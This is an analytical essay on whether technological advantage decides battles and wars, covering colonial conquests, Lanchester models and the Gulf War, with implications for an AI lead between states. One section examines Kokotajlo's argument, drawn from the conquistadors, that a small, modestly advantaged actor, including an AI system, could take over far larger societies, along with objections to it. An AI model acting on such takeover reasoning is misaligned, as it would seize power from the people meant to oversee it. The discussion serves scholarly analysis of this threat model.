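Real battles rarely meet these conditions. Niall MacKay's *Lanchester combat models* (2005) reports that the law does not fit the detailed records of Kursk, the great tank battle of 1943, very well. MacKay explains that a battle matching the assumptions would be a "constant bloody mêlée" in which nobody could collect good data, and that the battles with good data were probably a series of smaller fights. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) also notes that simulations of particular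 battles diverge from what happened, and attributes this to the many chance events in combat. Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's journal, find that air campaigns do not follow the square law either, and that attack and defence follow different patterns.

Having more soldiers may even raise an army's own losses. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites an analysis of historical land battles in which an attacker's casualties are proportional to the ratio of attackers to defenders raised to the power of 0.685. Doubling the attackers would therefore raise their casualties by about 60 percent, whereas under Lanchester's law it would reduce them. One likely reason is that extra soldiers who cannot get into the fight are still good targets.

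This matters for colonial wars because the larger army often could not get all its soldiers into the fight at once. MacKay works through a case in which a few very effective units face many weak ones. The strong side always has targets, but most of the weak side cannot shoot, so the early part of the battle is closer to a linear law, in which strength is effectiveness times numbers rather than numbers squared. Under a strict linear law, 10,000 soldiers would need only a twofold edge in effectiveness to match 20,000. They would lose 2,000 with a tenfold edge and 200 with a hundredfold one, almost the same as under the square law. The edge needed to match a larger army therefore depends heavily on which law applies, but well above that threshold, losses fall roughly in proportion to the edge under either law.

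A weapon's effectiveness depends on the conditions of the fight. At Omdurman, the Mahdists could do almost no harm from a kilometre away, which gave Kitchener's army an overwhelming advantage. That advantage almost vanished when fewer than 400 British lancers charged into a dry watercourse full of Mahdists and fought at arm's length. The lancers lost 21 dead in about two minutes, more than 40 percent of all the deaths in Kitchener's army that day.

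Kitchener fought the Battle of Atbara five months before Omdurman with much the same army, but at Atbara his troops were the attackers, against about 15,000 Mahdists in a fortified camp. They won, but 83 of them died, against 2,000 Mahdists. Fitting the square law to the killed and wounded gives Kitchener an edge of about fivefold at Atbara and between 50-fold and 85-fold at Omdurman, depending on how many Mahdists were there. The weapons had hardly changed in five months, so most of the difference must come from who attacked and over what ground.

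*Imperialism and War Technology* also argues that, in colonial wars generally, the new guns favoured the defender and African and Asian armies usually attacked. According to the summary, Europeans did not fully understand the defender's advantage until they charged at one another's machine guns in the First World War.

### Isandlwana

The best-known British defeat of the period came in January 1879, when Lord Chelmsford invaded the Zulu kingdom in southern Africa. His soldiers had artillery, rockets and the Martini-Henry, a modern breech-loading rifle. The Zulus had mostly spears and shields, and some older guns. Chelmsford camped below the hill of Isandlwana without digging trenches or drawing the wagons into a barricade. On the morning of 22 January he led much of his force away to look for the Zulu army.

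That army was somewhere else, and its commander, Ntshingwayo kaMahole, had outmanoeuvred him. Between 10,000 and 15,000 Zulus attacked the roughly 1,800 soldiers who remained, many of whom stood in a long thin line well in front of the camp. The Zulus went around both ends of the line and got in among the defenders. More than 1,300 of the British force and 1,000 to 3,000 Zulus died.

Chelmsford's decision to split his army was the kind of mistake that does the most damage under Lanchester's law. MacKay shows that an army that fights in N equal parts, one after another, has only one Nth of the strength it would have if it fought together. In his example, an army with twice the enemy's numbers wins even though each enemy soldier is three times as effective. If the enemy can fight the larger army one half at a time, the larger army loses and the enemy has nearly 60 percent of its soldiers left.

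British forces fought two other battles against the Zulus on the same day. At Inyezane a column on the march fought off an ambush. At Rorke's Drift, a supply post near Isandlwana, about 150 men held out overnight behind walls of grain bags and biscuit boxes. The table compares all three with the Sudanese battles of 1898.

| Battle | British side | Opponents | British side's dead | Opponents' dead | Exchange ratio in deaths |
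|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana, 1879 | 1,800 | 10,000–15,000 in action | Over 1,300 | 1,000–3,000 | About 1–2 |
| Inyezane, 1879 | 2,800 | 6,000 | 15 | 300–600 | 20–40 |
| Rorke's Drift, 1879 | 150 | 3,000–4,000 | 17 | At least 351 | 21 |
| Atbara, 1898 | 14,000 | 15,000 | 83 | 2,000 | 24 |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 25,800 | 35,000–50,000 | 48 | 12,000 | 250 |

The three Zulu battles come close to a controlled experiment, because the technological gap was almost the same in each. But the exchange ratio was at least nine times as high at Rorke's Drift as at Isandlwana, and the square law cannot explain both results with one value for the British edge. The British would have needed an edge of between 30 and 67 to win at Isandlwana, and evidently they did not have it. Under the same law, the defenders of Rorke's Drift would have needed an edge of several hundred, yet they held. The barricades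 kept most of the Zulus from fighting at the same time, and the Zulus withdrew long before they had lost their whole force.

Britain's large lead in technology made one-sided victories possible, but it did not reliably predict the result of any single battle. The Zulu won at Isandlwana, for example, but Britain then sent reinforcements, invaded again with 23,000 to 25,000 men, won the war by July and divided the Zulu kingdom among chiefs it chose.

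## What conquest needed besides better weapons

Europeans made some of their largest conquests long before they had machine guns or steamships. In the early sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, and about a thousand Portuguese took important ports around the Indian Ocean. In the eighteenth century, a British trading company conquered Bengal with a mostly Indian army. The gap in weapons was modest in several of these cases, especially in Asia, so they help separate the effect of technology from those of allies, money, disease and divisions among the opponents.

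### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people. Its soldiers fought with clubs and blades of obsidian, a volcanic glass that shattered against steel. Cortés beat some of the peoples he met on the way inland and allied with others. The emperor Moctezuma let him into Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for some months. In the summer of 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out at night and lost hundreds of men.

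Cortés recovered because Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, sheltered his men and joined him in a general war. Smallpox meanwhile killed people on both sides, including Moctezuma's successor. When Cortés returned in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives these rough figures, which come from Wikipedia. They imply that Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the attackers, or less. Thirteen small sailing ships built for the lake also helped Cortés cut off Tenochtitlan's food, and the city fell that August.

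Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 men. The Inca Empire had perhaps 10 million people. An epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread overland ahead of the Spaniards, had killed the emperor and his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons had then fought a civil war. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca. Pizarro's men ambushed him there, killed his retinue and took him alive. The large Inca army nearby did not attack.

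Pizarro gave orders through his captive, the Inca emperor Atahualpa, for months, then killed him and allied with Inca factions to take the capital, Cuzco. Once the Incas were familiar with Spanish soldiers, they could defeat them. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements. But he could not retake Cuzco, and his followers gradually left. The Spaniards did not control the whole region until 1572.

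### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515, faced opponents who also had steel and gunpowder. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and wanted ports, not whole empires. Timoji, an Indian privateer, urged him to attack Goa and supplied men. Albuquerque took the city in early 1510, lost it within months and took it again in November. In 1511 he captured Melaka, on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, with ships that Chinese merchants lent him for the landing.

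Albuquerque's clearest advantage was at sea. According to *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021), Portuguese ships could carry heavy guns and withstand their recoil, while some Asian merchant vessels didn't have iron nails. Few Asian states kept a navy. On land the advantage shrank quickly. In 1512 his ships' guns could not break a fort near Goa, and he took it only after his pikemen and gunners forced the defenders to retreat in the field. In 1513 he failed to take Aden when his officers lost control of the assault. In 1547 a later governor with 1,800 men chased 5,000 troops of the Sultan of Gujarat inland until he realised they were luring him away from his boats. He went back to the river, where the sultan's army would not follow him.

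De Jesus also gives a reason to distrust the most spectacular numbers. Portuguese chroniclers wrote that about 100 men defended Cochin against 80,000 in 1504. He thinks the attackers numbered 5,000 at most, and that the 130 or so Portuguese fought alongside Cochin's small army. By his estimates, the attackers outnumbered the Portuguese by less than 40 to one, not 800 to one, even without counting those allies.

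### Kokotajlo's argument and the objections

Kokotajlo argues from the three Iberian cases that a small force can quickly take over much larger societies, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the place, infighting, and technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better". He was answering people who thought an AI system would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. The argument also implies that a moderate lead in AI could give a state much more power than a comparison of forces on paper would suggest.

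Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains the European conquests. He does not think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He believes the Europeans' other advantage was experience. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas had never dealt with Europeans.

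The 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* described conquest as a way of gathering supporters. The invader wins a battle, gains allies, uses them in the next battle, and looks more and more like the side everyone else is about to join. An army that doubles with every victory grows from 500 to 128,000 in eight victories. One participant in the discussion compared this to an epidemic. Once the invader's advantage passes a threshold, the size of the conquest depends mainly on how many people there are to conquer. This is a form of the threshold view, because a slightly larger advantage can turn a failed raid into an empire, while increasing the advantage far beyond that may add little.

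The main objection came from Matthew Barnett, who argued in a reply to the original post that smallpox and other Old World diseases had broken both American empires, and that technology and strategy mattered comparatively little. He added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, whose people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured their emperor and won over Tlaxcala. He also thought deaths alone could not explain the outcome. Even if disease had killed nine-tenths of the Incas before Pizarro arrived, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spaniards about 6,000 to one, and Kokotajlo believed it had killed closer to half. Barnett answered that an empire that loses 90 percent of its people loses far more than 90 percent of its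 power, because its chain of command collapses and many survivors are sick or hungry.

This disagreement is about how well people can still organise after an epidemic, so population figures cannot settle it. Kokotajlo suggested comparing the conquests with the Black Death, which he expected had not let small bands of outsiders take over European governments. The comparison supports his claim less than it seems to, because the plague also struck Europe's potential invaders, whereas most Spaniards had some immunity to smallpox. He also cautioned that his claim might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories of the conquests.

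The native allies are a more serious difficulty. Another participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the peoples of Mexico sought allies against one another, and that the Spaniards left most local rulers in place for years afterwards. The Tlaxcalans saw the war of 1521 as a war against their old enemy, fought with Spanish help. One large coalition beat another, and the smallest member of the winning side ended up in charge, so it is misleading to say that 500 men conquered millions. Kokotajlo's model can account for this, but only if many people in the population are ready to change sides.

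It is also hard to say how much each advantage contributed. Before reading the histories, Kokotajlo ranked steel armour first among Cortés's technologies in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, but he gave that exact order only a 20 percent chance of being right. He later learned that many Spaniards had swapped their steel for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Cunning is even harder to measure, and he infers it largely from the conquerors' success. He denies having picked only successes, arguing that the Americas had no other empires as large and that there was only one Indian Ocean. But the cases should include Albuquerque's defeat at Aden and the Chinese fleet's victory over a Portuguese squadron in 1522.

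### The East India Company in India

The Company fought its first war against an Indian empire in 1686, when it attacked the Mughals, who then ruled most of the subcontinent. The Company lost, and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine before it could trade again. After 1707 the Mughal Empire broke up into states that fought one another, and the Company no longer faced a united opponent.

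Rivalry with the French turned the British East India Company into a conquering power, according to a book by Roy Moxham discussed in the review *Conquest of India*. The French had also shown how effective drilled infantry could be in 1746, when about 1,000 of their troops, most of them Indians with European training, beat an army of some 10,000 near Madras.

At Plassey in June 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 men, more than two-thirds of them Indian, against roughly 50,000 under the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. Clive had already conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals, and with the richest bankers in the province. Mir Jafar and two other commanders kept their troops out of the battle, which left the nawab with about 12,000. Under Lanchester's square law, Clive would have needed weapons and training nearly 280 times as effective to beat the whole army, but only 16 times as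 effective to beat the part that fought. Clive won, losing about 20 men. The conspiracy explains much more of this result than British guns do. Mir Jafar became nawab and, according to the UCF course page *Colonization of South Asia*, paid for the position with a large amount of land and 22 million rupees.

The Battle of Buxar in 1764 was a more genuine test of military strength. About 7,000 Company troops, fewer than 1,000 of them European, beat some 40,000 soldiers of the Mughal emperor and his allies. The emperor then granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

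| Battle | European troops | Local troops on their side | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melaka, 1511 | About 900 | 200–300 | Perhaps 20,000 |
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 1,000 | 80,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 | Very few | Several thousand, with a large army nearby |
| Plassey, 1757 | 900 | 2,100 | 50,000, of whom about 12,000 fought |
| Buxar, 1764 | 900 | 6,200 | 40,000 |

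Europeans did most of the fighting themselves only at Cajamarca, which was an ambush, and at Melaka, which they attacked from the sea. Elsewhere they needed large numbers of local soldiers, and in India they paid these soldiers with local money. Taxes from Bengal and loans from Indian bankers let the East India Company hire more troops, whose conquests brought in more taxes. By the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any other power in India.

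The defeat of Mysore, in southern India, shows how much advantages other than weapons mattered. Mysore had disciplined infantry, good artillery and war rockets, and in 1780 it destroyed an East India Company force of nearly 4,000 men at Pollilur. It lost its last war in 1799 to an opponent that was richer, controlled the sea and had the Indian state of Hyderabad on its side. In the early nineteenth century the Company's army had around 200,000 soldiers, the great majority of them Indian.

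### Hoffman and Sharman on why Europe expanded

Historians disagree about whether Europeans had a real military lead before they industrialised. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, argues that by the eighteenth century Europeans dominated gunpowder weapons, although the technology came from China and armies across Asia and the Middle East used it expertly. Gunpowder suited distant conquest because a few men in a ship or fort could use it to hold off many. Hoffman attributes Europe's lead to winner-take-all competition between rulers.

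In a simple version of his model, two rulers can fight over a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. Each pays a fixed cost b to enter the war, then chooses an amount of military effort, z, that costs c per unit. A ruler who can tax and borrow easily has a low c. The chance of winning equals the ruler's share of the total effort, so the first ruler's expected gain is

P · z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

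If c₂ is the higher of the two costs, both rulers find it worthwhile to fight only when

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

With equal costs, the prize must be worth at least four times the cost of entering. If one ruler's costs are three times the other's, it must be worth 16 times as much, and the weaker ruler will usually stay out. When both do fight, their total effort is P/(c₁ + c₂). Weapons improve through use in this model, because every unit of effort is another chance to discover something better. Progress therefore requires four conditions:

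1. Rulers fight often, which happens when the prize is large and they are fairly evenly matched.
2. They spend heavily, because raising money costs them little politically.
3. They rely on gunpowder and not on older methods such as mounted archery.
4. They can copy one another's improvements without much difficulty.

Western Europe met all four conditions for centuries, and Hoffman thinks no other part of Eurasia did. China fought mostly against nomads, whose fast cavalry made poor targets for early guns. Japan stopped fighting once it had unified. Indian rulers in the eighteenth century fought constantly with gunpowder weapons but found it hard to raise money.

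J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, rejects the idea that such a process explains European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman (2018) observes that the expeditions overseas were small bands that didn't use the massed infantry and large armies of the new warfare in Europe. He attributes their success to local support and allies, and above all to their deference to strong non-Western states. In *Empires of the weak*, Sharman (2019) adds disease as a cause of European success in the Americas, and argues that Europeans ruled the sea by default because Asian and African states cared mainly about land.

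Sharman's account fits the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries well. The Portuguese stayed close to their ships, and the East India Company apologised to the Mughals after they defeated it. The account is weaker for India after 1750, where the Company won pitched battles like Buxar with European-style infantry. The Company's command of the sea also gave it power over Mysore, regardless of why other states had neglected their navies. Hoffman's tournament model better explains why Europe's weapons and finances kept improving than how Pizarro's 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa.

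*Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) argues that even a slight military advantage was decisive against technologically isolated societies, such as those of the Americas. Pizarro's 168 men could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire, whose soldiers were familiar with both steel weapons and firearms. Europeans could expand against the most advanced Asian societies only after competition among themselves had further improved their forces, mostly after 1650.

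Small armies also founded empires without European help. At Panipat in 1526, Babur, the Central Asian prince who founded the Mughal Empire, beat the Sultan of Delhi's larger army. He had cannon and matchlock guns, but Subrahmanyam and Parker think his archers and cavalry mattered more. Babur himself suggested that the sultan could have hired enough extra soldiers to crush him but was too miserly.

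### How Ethiopia bought its way out of a gap

On 1 March 1896, an Ethiopian army destroyed an Italian army at Adwa. Italy had claimed a protectorate over Ethiopia under a treaty whose Italian and Amharic texts differed, and Emperor Menelik II had rejected the claim. For years he had bought modern rifles and artillery from European dealers and governments, including those of France and Russia. Some of the guns came from Italy, which had hoped to make him a client ruler.

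General Oreste Baratieri attacked with 56 guns and about 17,700 men, some 7,000 of them Eritreans. Menelik had roughly 100,000 men, most of them with firearms. The Italian columns lost touch with one another during a night march over mountains they had mapped badly, and the Ethiopians beat them one by one. Between 6,000 and 7,000 soldiers on the Italian side died, along with perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 Ethiopians. That October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

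The Italian side lost more men than it killed, a very different result from Kitchener's at Omdurman two years later. Rifles were one reason, but Menelik had also united most of Ethiopia's regional lords, and Baratieri had divided his army. Without the rifles, Menelik's numbers would have counted for much less. He could get modern weapons without matching Italian industry because Italy's European rivals were willing to sell them to him.

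Buying weapons closed the gap for a time but did not give Ethiopia the means to keep it closed. When Italy invaded again in 1935, it had aircraft, tanks and poison gas. Other powers imposed an arms embargo, which hurt Ethiopia far more than Italy because Italy made its own weapons. The Italians took the capital in seven months.

### Which of these conditions still exist

Several conditions that helped the early conquerors are missing between the United States and China. Neither country is technologically isolated, and neither population has immunity to common diseases that the other lacks. An attacker could use AI to design a pathogen, but it might well spread back to the attacker's own people. The Company paid for each war with taxes from territory it won in the last, but for either country to do the same, it would first have to seize and hold part of another nuclear power.

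Local allies like those who helped Cortés have only a partial counterpart today. American partners near China, including Japan and the Philippines, provide bases, ships and intelligence. They could help the United States win a limited war at sea, but none of them would march on Beijing as the Tlaxcalans marched on Tenochtitlan. The American or Chinese government could also bribe or persuade officials on the other side, but to repeat Plassey it would have to secretly win over the commanders of most of the opposing forces.

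Surprise is more likely to return. A secret AI system might find a way to attack that the victim had never considered, even though Washington and Beijing know far more about each other than Atahualpa knew about Pizarro. A cyberattack that cut leaders off from their forces would be the closest equivalent to Atahualpa's capture at Cajamarca. It would probably not bring the same obedience, because modern states have lines of succession and plan for the loss of their leaders.

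The early conquerors could also fail and try again. Cortés lost Tenochtitlan and came back a year later, and Albuquerque lost Goa and came back within months. Neither the Aztecs nor anyone in Goa could attack Spain or Portugal. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities within an hour, so an attack that only partly succeeded could destroy the attacker too.

Hoffman's tournament has the closest modern counterpart, in the rivalry between the United States and China. The two countries are fairly evenly matched, see a very large prize, spend heavily and copy each other's methods. They are not at war, but commercial and military competition can also drive improvement. In Hoffman's model, rivals like these progress quickly, but neither gains a lasting lead over the other because each adopts what the other discovers. Their lead over everyone else keeps growing. If AI follows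 that pattern, an American or Chinese lead will give the leader much more power over third countries than over its rival.

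## Why one-sided battles do not always decide wars

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness uses the Gulf War of 1991 as its main historical evidence for what a lead in AI could do. In that war, an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, with a ground campaign that lasted 100 hours. Situational Awareness reports that the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Most of these figures are accurate, but analysts still disagree about how much of the result came from technology. Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, also stayed in power after the defeat.

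### Checking the Gulf War figures

*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) counts 240 coalition dead among 795,000 troops in the 1991 Gulf War, or fewer than one in 3,000. A higher count of 292 may include more deaths from accidents. By either count, the loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which was also famously one-sided. Even the best published forecast of coalition casualties was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

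Iraqi deaths are much less certain. In March 1991 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said they were in the tens of thousands but that nobody was likely ever to know the number (Los Angeles Times, *Number of Iraqis Killed in War May Never Be Known*, 1991). Later estimates were mostly lower. The US Air Force's official survey put combat deaths in the air campaign at 10,000 to 12,000 and casualties in the ground war at up to 10,000 (PBS Frontline, *Iraqi death toll*). Conetta's *The Wages of War* (2003) puts total military deaths at 20,000 to 26,000. The Independent reported an outlier from John Heidenrich, a former American intelligence analyst, who thought the total might be as low as 1,500.

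Conetta's range and Biddle's 240 imply an exchange ratio between 83 and 108 to one. Heidenrich's figure would lower it to about six to one. Aschenbrenner's lower figure is therefore reasonable, but his upper one is about twice the top of Conetta's range.

The tank figures are plausible too. The coalition's VII Corps, which did the heaviest fighting, destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks and 1,224 armoured troop carriers, and lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

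Aschenbrenner's claim that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers is less well supported. According to Biddle, the coalition clearly outnumbered them in the theatre as a whole. But it did not outnumber them in several of the most important battles, and it won those just as easily.

### Why the Iraqis lost so badly

Biddle, a military analyst, argues that technology and Iraqi weakness together explain the result. The coalition's new weapons were so deadly because Iraqi troops made mistakes that a skilled army would have avoided.

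He first rejects simpler explanations. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back, so the coalition still had opponents after the bombing. Superior tanks cannot be the whole answer, because the US Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did while mostly using M60s from the 1960s, which lacked the heat-sensing sights and advanced armour of the Army's M1A1. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s usually lost to a highly trained practice enemy that simulated Iraqi-type tanks.

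Biddle's best evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, three American cavalry troops advanced through a sandstorm into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. One troop, with nine tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and the Americans lost two, one to Iraqi fire and one to friendly fire.

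The Iraqis had made three serious mistakes:

- They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed where the tanks were, and American shells went through the sand, through the tank and out the other side.
- They barely used their artillery to support their tanks and infantry.
- Their forward observation posts gave no warning. Weeks of air raids had taught crews to stay out of their vehicles, so many tanks were probably empty or only partly manned when the Americans opened fire.

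### Refighting the battle by computer

Researchers recorded the battle in enough detail to rerun it in a simulation and change one condition at a time. Biddle selected runs that tested two Iraqi errors, the poor positions and the lack of warning. They also tested two American technical advantages, control of the air and heat-sensing sights that could find targets through the sandstorm. The attackers in the real battle had 68 armoured vehicles.

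| American forces | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Both | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning only | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No heat-sensing sights | Both | 16 |
| No heat-sensing sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No heat-sensing sights or control of the air | Both | 40 |
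| Full technology, but a badly strung-out formation | Both | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither error, American losses rose from two vehicles to almost 50, while Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground level until its crew can see a target. American crews therefore cannot spot it through their sights at long range, and the two sides fight at a distance where both can see.

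Correcting one error hardly helped the Iraqis while the Americans had all their technology. When the Americans had no heat-sensing sights, the same correction more than doubled American losses, from 16 to 39. Better weapons thus raise the standard a defender has to meet. Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but may change little in a war between two skilled ones.

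These results support a narrower version of Aschenbrenner's claim. Technology was essential, since American losses rose twentyfold when the attackers had neither the sights nor control of the air. But the same technological lead could produce either a massacre of the defenders or heavy losses for the attackers, depending on how well the defenders fought.

The simulation run without Iraqi errors also assumes much more than the correction of two mistakes. Biddle (1997) explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the simulation gives every soldier American levels of skill unless the researchers introduce a mistake. Few armies meet that standard, and it is hard to say how close China's would come because it has not fought a large war since invading Vietnam in 1979.

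### Replies to Biddle

The political scientist Daryl Press argued that either superior technology or superior skill alone would have been enough. According to Biddle's summary, Press cited a fight near the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and another at Wadi al-Batin, where American armour held even though Iraqi tanks fired from very close range.

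Biddle answered that defending, as the Marines did at Burqan, is much easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored between four and 11 hits, which is very poor shooting at that distance. Even so, they knocked out four M1A1s by hitting the thinner side or rear armour.

Press and Biddle disagree partly because they were explaining different things. Press asked why the coalition won so easily, while Biddle asked why its loss rate was a tenth of that of the most successful earlier attackers. Press could be right that either advantage alone would have brought victory, even if Biddle is right that the coalition's losses were so low only because it had both.

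Other critics stressed different causes. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited the coalition's better knowledge of what was happening on the battlefield, and accused Biddle of drawing too much from one short engagement. Biddle replied that the simulations filled eight of his article's 40 pages and that the rest used other evidence. Thomas Keaney emphasised air power. Press later called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (2001), and credited the training and equipment of American and British ground troops. Mueller complained in *The Perfect Enemy* (1995) that most accounts ignored the Iraqi army's poor morale. Poor morale explains the mass surrenders at the border better than the fighting at 73 Easting, where the Republican Guard counterattacked after losing its positions.

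AI could weaken Biddle's distinction between technology and skill. Software that watches for an approaching enemy, directs artillery and warns a commander about exposed tanks would do some of the work that the Iraqi army did badly. A leader with such systems might fight better without years of training. But a follower could use slightly older software to avoid the most basic mistakes, and in the simulations avoiding mistakes helped the defender more than any new weapon would have helped the attacker. The effect of an AI lead on battle would then depend on whether the follower's systems were good enough to prevent those mistakes, as well as on the size of the lead.

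### What the victory of 1991 settled

The coalition fully achieved its declared aim of freeing Kuwait, but it had much less influence over what happened inside Iraq. After the ceasefire, Shia Muslims in the south and Kurds in the north rose against Saddam. According to a US Air Force history, he crushed both revolts, partly with armed helicopters that the ceasefire terms allowed him to fly, and about 20,000 Shia were killed. He stayed in power until an invasion removed him in 2003.

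The historian Carter Malkasian thinks the Gulf War's largest effect was on American ideas. His *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes a widespread belief that precise weapons had brought a "revolution in military affairs" and could win wars cheaply without large armies. The air campaigns over Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s seemed to confirm this belief. In 1998 the British scholar Lawrence Freedman warned that weaker opponents would avoid the decisive battle that suited the United States and would instead play for time, inflict pain and wear down American political support for the war.

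### How often the stronger side wins

Statistical studies of past wars suggest that Freedman's warning describes a long-term trend. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examined about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side had at least five times the other's material power, measured by population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 71 percent of them, but its success rate fell with each half-century.

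| Period | Wars won by the stronger side |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1998 | 45.0% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes much of this to strategy. He classes each side's approach as direct if it tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, or indirect if it tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76 percent of the wars. When they used opposite approaches, the weaker side won 63 percent. A weak army that meets a strong one in open battle, as the Mahdists did at Omdurman, is fighting the kind of battle the strong army fights best.

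The study has two limits as evidence about technology. It measures strength by soldiers and population, so a large but technologically backward army counts as strong. It also leaves out disputes in which the weaker side gave in without fighting, and those may be the cases where superior power works best.

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson (2009) come closer to testing technology itself in *Rage Against the Machines*. They studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments and occupiers won 81 percent of those that began before the First World War and only 40 percent of the later ones. Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per vehicle, and found that more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Foreign occupiers were also more likely to lose, as were armies fighting insurgents with outside support.

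Lyall and Wilson argue that vehicles separate soldiers from the population. An army on foot buys food locally, walks through villages and talks to people, so it learns who the insurgents are. An army in vehicles gets its supplies from large bases and sees much less, so it punishes the wrong people and drives some of them to the other side. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, and found that the lighter 101st Airborne gathered information better than the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry Division.

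The main difficulty is that armies became mechanised in the same century that nationalism spread and empires lost their legitimacy, and a statistical model can only partly allow for this. The comparison of the two divisions has a similar problem, because they worked in different provinces. The study makes a good case that vehicles don't help armies find insurgents, but a less convincing one that vehicles caused most of the fall in the success rate.

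AI might remove the weakness that Lyall and Wilson describe, because it can search phone records, drone video and captured documents for people soldiers would never meet. American special forces in Iraq did something similar without modern AI. Malkasian explains how General Stanley McChrystal joined surveillance, intelligence and raiding teams into one network, which used the material from each raid to plan the next. The network killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, and disrupted his organisation, but finding insurgents faster did not give Iraq a government that its people would obey.

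### Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan shows how much military and political results can differ. In October 2001 the United States attacked the Taliban government with satellite-guided bombs, drones and small teams of special forces who directed air strikes for Afghan allies. The allies forced the Taliban to gather where American aircraft could hit them, and the government soon collapsed.

The Taliban then returned as insurgents. The United States raised its force to about 100,000 troops and later cut it to 8,400, relying more on drones and raids. Drone strikes and raids killed many commanders, but the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving. The Taliban won without closing the technological gap because they only had to outlast a foreign power that cared less about Afghanistan than they did.

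American technology did better against the Islamic State, which had seized parts of Iraq and Syria. Aircraft and drones destroyed its defences, while Iraqi and Kurdish troops did the heavy fighting on the ground and retook Mosul and Raqqa with few American losses. As in many earlier conquests, local soldiers turned superior firepower into control of territory.

### The war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Claude has supported American operations, making this one of the first wars in which one side has had access to a frontier model. The United States would have controlled the air without it, so the war is an imperfect test of what such a model adds.

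The United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes in the 39-day first phase, or over 300 a day. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. According to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), these attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and hit several radars, and seven American service members died. American losses were small by the standards of most wars.

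The article, published in June, nevertheless concludes that the United States had not achieved its objectives, although it was "by every metric far more powerful than Iran". The Iranian government had survived and had tight control over the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf that carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war.

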